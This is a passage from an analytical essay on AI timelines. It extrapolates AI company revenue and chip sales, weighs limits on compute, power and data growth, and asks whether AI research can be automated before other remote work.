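|---|---|
| Linear | $74 billion |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling | $102–112 billion |
| Constant growth rate | $109–124 billion |
| Actual | $115.8 billion |

Constant growth was the most accurate forecast, but the gradual slowdown was only slightly off, because it would have affected only the second doubling. The current growth rate is better evidence for choosing between them. Under the slowdown, the doubling time would have lengthened by now from about a year to 17 months or more, but Nvidia's revenue took just under 12 months to double most recently.

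At a run rate of $463 billion, about 5.4 doublings remain. The next table applies the formula to both starting points, with different slowdowns.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Seven doublings from April 2025 | 5.4 doublings from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years (2032) | 5.3 years (early 2032) |
| 10% | 10 years (2035) | 7 years (2033) |
| 20% | 15 years (2040) | 9 years (early 2036) |
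| 25% | 19.5 years (late 2044) | 11 years (late 2037) |
| 30% | 26 years (2051) | 14 years (2040) |
| 40% | 52 years (2077) | 22 years (late 2048) |

Erdil wrote that his exact figure matters for the date but not for the conclusion, since any slowdown would put full automation decades away. That is inconsistent with the table, where a 10% slowdown gives ten years and a 20% slowdown gives 15, even starting from April 2025. The case for a wait of several decades requires growth to slow substantially.

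The dates in the right-hand column are so much earlier mainly because the calculation restarts the slowdown. It assumes that the next doubling will take as long as the last and that only later doublings will take longer. If the next doubling already takes 1.43 times as long, the date in the 30% row moves from 2040 to early 2046, which is close to Erdil's original median. A sudden break like the one in 2000 could delay that date further. If Nvidia keeps doubling yearly for three more years and its growth then slows tenfold, it reaches $20 trillion in the early 2050s.

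A fixed threshold also makes the slow forecasts too early, because wages rise. If the world's wage bill for remote jobs grows by 4% a year before adjusting for inflation, reaching the threshold takes only about four months longer with constant revenue growth, but the 30% slowdown extends the time from 14 years to 23 because the extra doublings come when growth is slowest.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

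Erdil's threshold is a wage bill, so the revenue of companies that sell AI services is arguably a closer match than chip sales. Revenue at the two largest of these companies has grown much faster than Nvidia's.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | about $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $7 billion |
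| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |

Anthropic's figures for 2026 come from its stock-market filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its 2025 figure follows from growth rates in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. OpenAI's figures are less certain, because Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on an unnamed person and gives only approximate growth rates for the earlier quarters. Bloomberg also warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

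Together they took in $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. That is 0.5% of Erdil's $20 trillion, so their revenue would have to double 7.5 times to get there. It grew by about 47% in the quarter, and if it kept growing at that rate, it would reach the threshold in early 2030, two years before Nvidia's. If the growth rate instead fell by 30% with each doubling, it would get there in about 2041, almost the same date as in the Nvidia calculation. The date depends much more on whether growth is assumed to slow than on which revenue series is used.

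Revenue growth already seems to be slowing at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company told investors in its filing, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion in October and November, and ended November nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Two months is a short record, but a company whose revenue doubled every five months would have grown by about 30% in that time.

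Run rates can mislead forecasters. OpenAI's combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent product usage, so it can change for reasons other than sales. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected it to reach $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. In September 2026, press reports put it near $70 billion. By November the figure was $50 billion, a revision that Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) attributes partly to different accounting. A forecaster who extrapolated from the $20 billion and $70 billion figures would have badly overestimated the growth rate.

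Booked revenue is more reliable, although not all of it comes from AI doing someone's job. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers.

### Tying revenue to capability

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates revenue, but towards the Automated Coder, a much nearer milestone than Erdil's. In August 2026 it fitted the run rate *R* of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of to the calendar:

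$$R = R_0 \cdot 10^{\,\Delta\text{ECI}/15}$$

Here *R*₀ is the current run rate and ΔECI is the number of points gained since. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, which is about what the index gains in a year. The forecasters then guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, and find the date when the extrapolation reaches that amount.

An advantage of this approach is that the revenue forecast slows down if data centres grow more slowly, and speeds up if AI starts to automate research. The approach leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of computing power that serves customers. The group doesn't expect tenfold growth to last either. Its median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by 14 to 17 months.

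Anthropic's third quarter came in slightly below that range. Growth of 47% a quarter is 4.7-fold a year, so if the index gains 15 points a year, revenue now grows tenfold in about 22 points. OpenAI's autumn results are harder to reconcile with the method. It released GPT-6.2, which predicts text far better than GPT-5.2 did, but its revenue stalled, and Hindustan Times blames much of the stall on the model's lacklustre debut. A more capable model evidently doesn't always raise revenue, at least within a couple of months.

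Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating revenue, time horizons and coding uplift gave him basically the same date for an Automated Coder, and he takes this as some reason for more confidence. But he guessed the required level for all three himself, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the levels had come from different people or from data. The group also acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards inputs that confirmed their views.

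### Whether revenue is the right measure

One objection is that revenue lags behind capability, because firms need time to buy AI services, reorganise work around them and learn to trust the results. Erdil's milestone includes this delay, so his date will be too late as an estimate of when AI could first do the work.

The lag seems fairly short where AI is already useful. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But coding has been one of Anthropic's strongest markets, and software firms may adopt AI faster than hospitals or governments.

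Prices are a more serious problem for the $20 trillion threshold. Revenue equals the wage bill only if AI charges about as much as the people it replaces. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, $2 trillion would be enough. Nvidia's revenue would reach that in late 2028 at constant growth, and in the first half of 2029 even with Erdil's 30% slowdown. Customers would probably buy more work if it were cheaper, which would raise the revenue needed. Erdil expects AI workers to be no cheaper than people at first, because they will need so much computing power. His threshold therefore depends on a separate forecast of how much value each chip produces. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI has already cut prices aggressively. Lower prices make revenue grow more slowly than use.

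Chip sales have the opposite bias because they reflect what investors expect AI to earn, which can far exceed what it earns now. Nvidia's quarterly revenue is more than four times that of Anthropic and OpenAI combined. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in a quarter when its revenue was about $10 billion. OpenAI is therefore spending investors' money as well as customers'.

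Some of that money comes from the chip industry. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were among the companies that put $26 billion into Anthropic alongside its stock-market listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A supplier that invests in its customers can raise its sales for a time without anyone automating more work. But $26 billion is less than 25% of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter, so this arrangement alone can't explain the growth.

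Nvidia appears to expect further growth. By October 2026 it had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. These commitments make a sharp fall in revenue in 2027 less likely, but they are only evidence of what Nvidia expects. If customers' earnings disappoint, chip sales could drop even while AI use grows. A timeline extrapolated from Nvidia's revenue would then be too long, just as it would be too short during a bubble.

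Labour's share of the economy would be the most direct measure of Erdil's milestone, and extrapolating its trend puts the milestone a century or more away. He rejects that forecast, with good reason. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* guessed in 2025 that AI had probably automated less than 0.5% of US GDP. A process that small can double several times before it shows up in national statistics. If the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI doubled four more times, it would still be less than 9% of $20 trillion. Labour's share might hardly move until the last three or four doublings, so we can't use its past trend to tell whether automation will come in 2032 or 2060.

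### The bet on Nvidia and big-company investment

Enough data now exists for a provisional score on the first bet in *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*. For the short-timelines side to win, both Nvidia's data-centre revenue and AI investment by big companies had to double in the year to late 2026.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue passed easily. It rose by 110% in the year to October, from $51.2 billion to $107.6 billion, according to Nvidia.

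Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet made $207 billion of capital investments in the third quarter, up 83% from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Over the first nine months the increase was 93%, according to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

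The four companies planned to spend $232 billion in the fourth quarter. That would be at least double their spending a year earlier only if they spent $116 billion or less in the last quarter of 2025, and $116 billion is barely more than they spent in the quarter before that. The Financial Times total for the full year, about $740 billion, is 80% higher than the 2025 total of $410 billion in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. All these totals include some spending unrelated to AI, so AI investment alone may have grown faster.

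On the bet's literal wording, the side with short timelines almost certainly loses. But the result doesn't show that growth has become linear, since investment that rises by 80% a year still doubles about every 14 months. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71%, while its data-centre sales to everyone else nearly tripled, according to Tom's Hardware. The bet counted only big-company investment, so it excluded much of this growth. Some of the extra spending also went on higher prices, especially for memory chips, so computing power grew by less than spending did.

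## Whether compute can keep growing at its recent pace

Investment can't grow by 80% a year for long, and many forecasters expect AI progress to slow when that growth ends. So they see a fairly high chance of reaching the milestone in each of the next few years, while compute is still growing quickly, and a lower yearly chance after that.

How much a slowdown changes the median forecast depends on how likely the milestone is to arrive before the slowdown. The next table illustrates this with invented percentages. Each row uses the same yearly chance of reaching the milestone from 2027 to 2030, assuming AI hasn't reached it already. After 2030, the yearly chance either stays the same or drops to a third of that.

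| Yearly chance, 2027–2030 | Median if the chance stays the same | Median if it drops to a third |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Early 2030 | Early 2030 |
| 12% | Mid-2032 | Mid-2035 |
| 6% | Early 2038 | Early 2053 |

The slowdown in compute growth doesn't change the median forecast of someone who already expects the milestone by 2030, but it adds 15 years to the median of someone who starts with a 6% chance of reaching it each year. Expecting the slowdown therefore widens the gap between short and long forecasts.

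### Spending and hardware

Compute grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more:

$$\text{compute growth} = \text{spending growth} \times \text{growth in compute per dollar}$$

Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the investment plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion. At $725 billion, they would invest 77% more than the $410 billion they invested in 2025. A dollar buys about 1.4 times as much AI compute each year, so compute should grow about 2.5-fold (1.77 × 1.4). Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity from chip sales has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The match is partly luck, because the four companies also pay for buildings and buy only some of the world's chips. If spending levelled off, growth would fall to about 1.4-fold a year.

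The compute in the largest training runs has grown faster, at about five times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Part of the difference came from longer runs. Companies can't keep lengthening them, because each new product would take too long. A company can also give training a larger share of its chips, but only until training uses them all.

Spending growth has a limit too. World output is around $120 trillion a year, so 5% of it is $6 trillion. At 77% a year, the four companies' investment would reach that amount in

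$$t = \frac{\ln(6000/725)}{\ln 1.77} \approx 3.7 \text{ years}$$

The four companies' combined annual spending would be $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028, $4.0 trillion in 2029 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. It would reach 5% of world output in about four years if output grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, or in 3.7 years if output stays constant. That share isn't a physical limit, but investment of all kinds takes up only about a quarter of world output, so four companies would be making a fifth of all investment. Within ten years, their spending would equal all of world output.

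The companies are already short of cash. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, while Microsoft had a surplus of only $18.6 billion, according to Finance.ua. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the big data-centre companies could invest $1,163 billion in 2027. That is about 60% more than the four largest plan to invest in 2026, so the bank expects growth to slow.

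Investors have become less patient. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value in a day after its October results, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). But Alphabet's cloud sales had more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's Azure had grown by 48%. The investment clearly earns something, but it is unclear whether it earns enough to justify another doubling.

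### Repeating this decade's growth

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, works out what happens if funding stops growing. He compares the machines that train the largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The leading models of 2024 used about 100,000 of the faster H100s, and he expected one site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That would be a 160-fold increase in computing power over four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

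Its cost rises 2.35-fold a year, from about $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become far more useful by then. From 2022 to 2028 computing power would grow about 2,000-fold. At 1.4 times a year, another 2,000-fold increase takes

$$\frac{\ln 2000}{\ln 1.4} \approx 22 \text{ years}$$

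which gives 2050.

Readers of the post challenged the factor of 1.4. One argued that chip makers may have to give up much of their profit margin if investment stalls, but Nesov calculates that this would shorten the 22 years by only 2.8. Another expected chip production to keep growing by 30% a year and chips to improve by 20% a year. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and the repeat would take 17 years instead of 22. If funding stops growing, a long slowdown therefore follows under a range of assumptions.

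The date when funding stops is much less certain. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, up from $88 billion of investment in 2026, according to Finance.ua. This is only a plan and covers more than one training machine, but the amount is twice what Nesov thought barely plausible for 2028.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Growth in compute could slow before funding runs out, because larger projects take longer. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how lead time, from planning a project to using the result, increases with the project's size.

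| What a company must do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

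Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time for building it. Investors unsure of their returns prefer to expand in steps and see the results of each before paying for the next, so longer lead times also mean longer pauses between steps. If the 2025 trend continued, one company would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

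The delay per step is the weak point of this estimate. Epoch AI allows that the delay could be as short as four months, and its *Our latest work* reports a later finding that companies can build gigawatt data centres in two years or less. The forecast also started from compute spending at OpenAI that grew 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. However, Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

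Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman turned this reasoning into a timeline in a podcast about AI up to 2040, also from September 2025. They expected a training run of 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030, which they put at about 1,000 times the largest runs then. That is comparable to the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which they estimated at 10,000-fold. AI might then need perhaps another 100-fold increase in compute to do the remaining cognitive tasks, which would take until about 2034 with slower construction.

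They gave 2034 and 2035 as their most likely dates for AI that can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person. One of them put the median as much as a decade later, seeing more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. They expected robots to take over much of the physical work by about 2038. They declined to forecast beyond 2040 because robots that build data centres and factories could make compute grow quickly again.

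### From slower compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares METR's time horizons with OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 to estimate how slower compute growth would affect AI's abilities. It estimates OpenAI's spending from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, counting final training runs and experiments but not the chips that serve users. Converting dollars into operations required some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them. Both the time horizon and compute grew roughly exponentially, and the time horizon doubled about as often as compute did.

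Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\varphi} E^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *E* is experimental compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. The first equation makes the horizon depend on effective compute. In the second, experiments improve the algorithms, and a larger *φ* means that further improvements become harder to find more quickly. After a while, *A* grows λ/*φ* times as fast as *E*. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, and the horizon rises as a power *γ* of effective compute, then

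$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

where *g* is a growth rate. With *γ* at about 0.45 and λ/*φ* at about 0.95, the multiplier is 0.89, which fits the near-equal slopes. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues let researchers' labour contribute as well, the drop is about 45% instead of 50%.

They then fed in OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow down from about 2028.

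| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the growth towards them happens after compute has slowed.

As a check, the researchers looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. Two families is a small sample. If the levelling-off is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

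The specific delays already look too long. They are calculated from a baseline in which the horizon doubles every seven months, but it has grown faster since 2024. The horizon was 16 hours in April 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would reach a working month of 167 hours after 3.4 doublings, in mid-2027. Even the 80% horizon, which was about four hours for the best model in April 2026, would reach a month in early 2028. Most of the growth would come before the projected slowdown.

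Recent data also cast doubt on the proportional rule. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year. The comparison is rough because the compute total includes serving users. But if something other than compute sped up the horizon's growth, a slowdown in compute would not necessarily slow that growth by the same proportion.

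### Power, chips and data

AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Chips do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, power capacity must still grow 1.8-fold a year, reaching roughly 550 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That is 18 times New York State's peak demand, so electricity limits growth at about the same time as money does.

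Before then, power seems more likely to delay particular sites than to stop growth. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, and OpenAI alone wants more than ten gigawatts of data centres in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Companies can afford to pay more for electricity. Servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, so even if every other cost doubled, including electricity, the total would rise by only 40%. Local opposition could still slow construction, however much companies are willing to pay.

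Chip supply is tight now. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, rather than the processors. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Supply can still jump when a manufacturer expands. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Raw compute, which counts only operations, may also understate the growth. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because agents also depend on memory and on fast connections between chips.

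Nesov expects a tighter limit from 2028. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), he argues that chip output will then depend on the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. From about 2032, retiring old chips would start to cancel out new production. He gives a 50% chance that AI progress takes off by 2032. If it doesn't, he thinks the next large increase in compute might not come until robots have expanded industry, in 2044 to 2050. One reader replied that TSMC would learn from the present shortage and that rival chip designers would fill any gap. That could postpone the limit, but building more lithography machines takes years.

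Text is the scarcest kind of data. Models read it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nesov estimates that a model trained in 2026 with 4 × 10²⁷ operations might ideally use 400 trillion tokens, if it activates only a small part of its network for each token. Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team reported datasets of 36 to 40 trillion tokens in 2025. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, which gives at most 200 trillion. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028 would ideally use 1,400 trillion, more than developers could comfortably supply by repeating text.

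Reinforcement learning doesn't use up text in this way. In 2025 Nesov doubted that it gave models new abilities, citing an experiment in which the original model overtook the trained one when both had many attempts at each problem. The new mathematics of 2026 greatly weakens that doubt. OpenAI's figures show a large gain in text prediction between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a shortage of text doesn't seem to have stopped progress there yet.

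### How growth might continue

Leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15 to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, they will use about 80% within five years. World supply now seems to be growing more slowly than that, so they would reach that share sooner.

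Revenue may bring in more investment. Edelman's rule of thumb in the Epoch AI podcast is that investors will put in about ten times what AI earns in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue was $108 billion annualized, and total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion, so the rule fits well now. By this rule, $7.1 trillion of investment in 2030 requires about $700 billion of revenue, which the two companies could reach by growing a little over 60% a year. But the rule describes what investors do at today's scale, and in 2030 they would still have to find more than $6 trillion a year beyond what AI earns.

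Doubling economic growth would do little to prolong the recent pace of compute growth. If AI immediately raised the growth of world output from 5% to 10% a year, AI investment growing at 77% a year would reach 5% of output only about five months later than it otherwise would. To sustain the recent pace, the industries that build chips, power plants and data centres would have to grow nearly as fast as AI investment. Robots that build more robots might eventually allow that, but not in time to fund the expansion in 2028.

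Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, power and data can continue until 2030, unless investors lose confidence, regulators step in or supplies run short. Growth could still slow soon afterwards, but a slowdown doesn't mean that compute stops growing. Suppose yearly chip purchases, which have grown 2.5-fold a year, now stay flat in dollars. The same spending still buys 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. If no chips are retired, the total stock grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and about 1.5-fold in the fourth.

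Better algorithms could also keep progress going. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, although their 95% interval runs from 2 to 37. Compute in the largest runs grows 5-fold a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows 17.5-fold. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold and algorithmic progress held steady, effective compute would still grow 4.9-fold a year. A time horizon that now doubles every four months would then double every seven months, and seven doublings would take about four years. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, because researchers need more compute to improve algorithms, each doubling would take 19 months and seven would take 11 years.

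### Evidence by 2028

Investment will probably give the earliest sign of whether growth is slowing. If the four companies invest $2.3 trillion in 2028, they will have kept up 2026's pace of growth. If they invest $1.2 trillion, about what Bank of America expects for 2027 from the big data-centre companies, spending will have levelled off. The computing power of newly sold chips is a better measure than the total stock, which keeps growing quickly for a year or two after spending stops. Growth of 2.5-fold a year through 2028 would count against Nesov's date for the slowdown, and growth near 1.4-fold would support it. Epoch AI already sees hints of a slowdown in chip sales, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

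OpenAI's target for 2027 is one way to test the lead-time argument. If the company reaches about 12 gigawatts on schedule, the longer lead times of larger projects are not yet holding it back. Construction delays would support the argument only if demand remained strong, because weak demand would also lead the company to build less.

The effects of a compute slowdown will take longer to appear in capability scores. One reader of Nesov's 2025 post guessed that if compute and hiring stopped growing, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its pace. A slowdown in chip purchases in 2028 might therefore not show clearly in the scores until 2030 or 2031. Whitfill and colleagues' rule could be tested sooner if research compute grows at different rates across companies, because those with slower growth should also improve more slowly.

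## Whether AI research can be automated before other work

If growth in compute slows around 2028, more of the progress will have to come from better algorithms, and forecasters with short timelines expect AI to find many of them. They assume that AI will be able to do AI research well before it can do most other jobs, and that faster research will bring every later milestone forward. If AI can't take over research until it can take over office work in general, faster research will come too late for office work to be automated much sooner.

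*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. Nearly all of it happens on computers, and much of it has clear measures of success. A company that automated it would gain a big advantage over its rivals. AI companies also have more data on their own work than on anyone else's, and they understand it better. The paper's 22 authors, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, add that under "some tentative extrapolations", AI will be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

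Erdil thinks a researcher's job is harder than this view implies. Describing it as writing code and reasoning about results leaves out much of the messy detail of a real workplace. He expects AI research to be not much easier to automate than remote work in general. He concedes that his arguments aren't very strong, because nobody knows how complex a researcher's job is.

Even if Erdil is right about how hard AI research is to automate, it would probably be automated before his milestone is reached. That milestone covers essentially every remote job, so it won't be reached until the hardest ones are automated. Research would come last only if it were among the hardest. His argument better supports the claim that research won't be automated *many years* earlier. AI can also speed up research long before it can do the whole job.

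### Work that a program can check

AI has improved very quickly at research tasks that can be scored automatically. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

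In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic asked AI agents how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The imperfect transfer supports Erdil, because the agents did extremely well on a score that was only a stand-in for what the researchers wanted.

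Evidence on messier work is mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else, and it found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. Finding it would normally have taken two or three days. Another copy of Claude decided which sessions counted as successes, so the 76% could easily be too high. But such a large rise would be surprising if messiness were a fixed barrier.

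However, Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model "well below" its human engineers at automated AI research, and METR's tests supported this judgment.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at ordinary work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the ability to improve algorithms a narrow capability, and the ability to produce economic output a broad capability. Their model connects the two like this:

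$$A \to C_1 \to \dot{A} \to A, \qquad\qquad A \to C_2 \to Y$$

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *Ȧ* is the rate at which it improves. *C*₁ is narrow capability, *C*₂ is broad capability and *Y* is economic output. Better algorithms raise both capabilities, but only the narrow one helps find the next improvement. The loop on the left can therefore speed up while broad capability and economic output, on the right, barely increase.

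Suppose that narrow capability rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, while broad capability rises only with the fifth root of efficiency. If efficiency grows 32-fold, AI becomes 32 times as good at improving algorithms but only twice as good at everything else. These numbers are invented, but there is a plausible reason for such a gap. An agent working on algorithms can test a change and quickly see whether it helped. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in fields such as biology may depend on feedback from the real world that is slower, noisier and more expensive.

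Cunningham and colleagues admit that their clean division is a strong simplification. Narrow progress would probably cover mathematics and most coding as well as algorithms, and it could spill over into other work. For example, an AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost any job. Timelines depend heavily on how much spills over. If little does, AI could outperform human AI researchers in 2027 and Erdil could still be right that automating remote work will take until about 2045.

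Progress could be uneven within AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues expect bigger gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run more efficiently, than where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total compute required falls to 55%, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Improving that process further can't raise the overall gain above twofold. Progress would speed up and then stall unless AI also improved the other process.

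### Research taste

Research taste is the skill of judging which problems matter, which experiments are worth running and which results to trust. It is hard to check, and Anthropic says people are still better at it.

Anthropic's main evidence on taste comes from 129 moments in real research sessions, recorded between January and March 2026, when a researcher took an unproductive detour. Anthropic showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and what the researcher had done. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

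This doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, and the model might do much worse where the researcher chose well. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative. But choosing the next step in a debugging session is a much smaller decision than choosing what a team should work on for six months.

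Research from outside the company has produced mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who found that AI was weak in both taste and execution when it attempted research on its own.

Anthropic argues that taste in choosing research directions may matter less than people think, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI does the other 95% instantly, the same people could do 20 times as much research, even if AI has no taste.

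That figure is probably too optimistic. Anthropic itself expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it, and the 5% doesn't include that review. Researchers may also develop their taste by doing the work that AI would take over. Still, Anthropic seems right that poor taste alone wouldn't prevent a large speed-up.

### How much AI speeds up technical work

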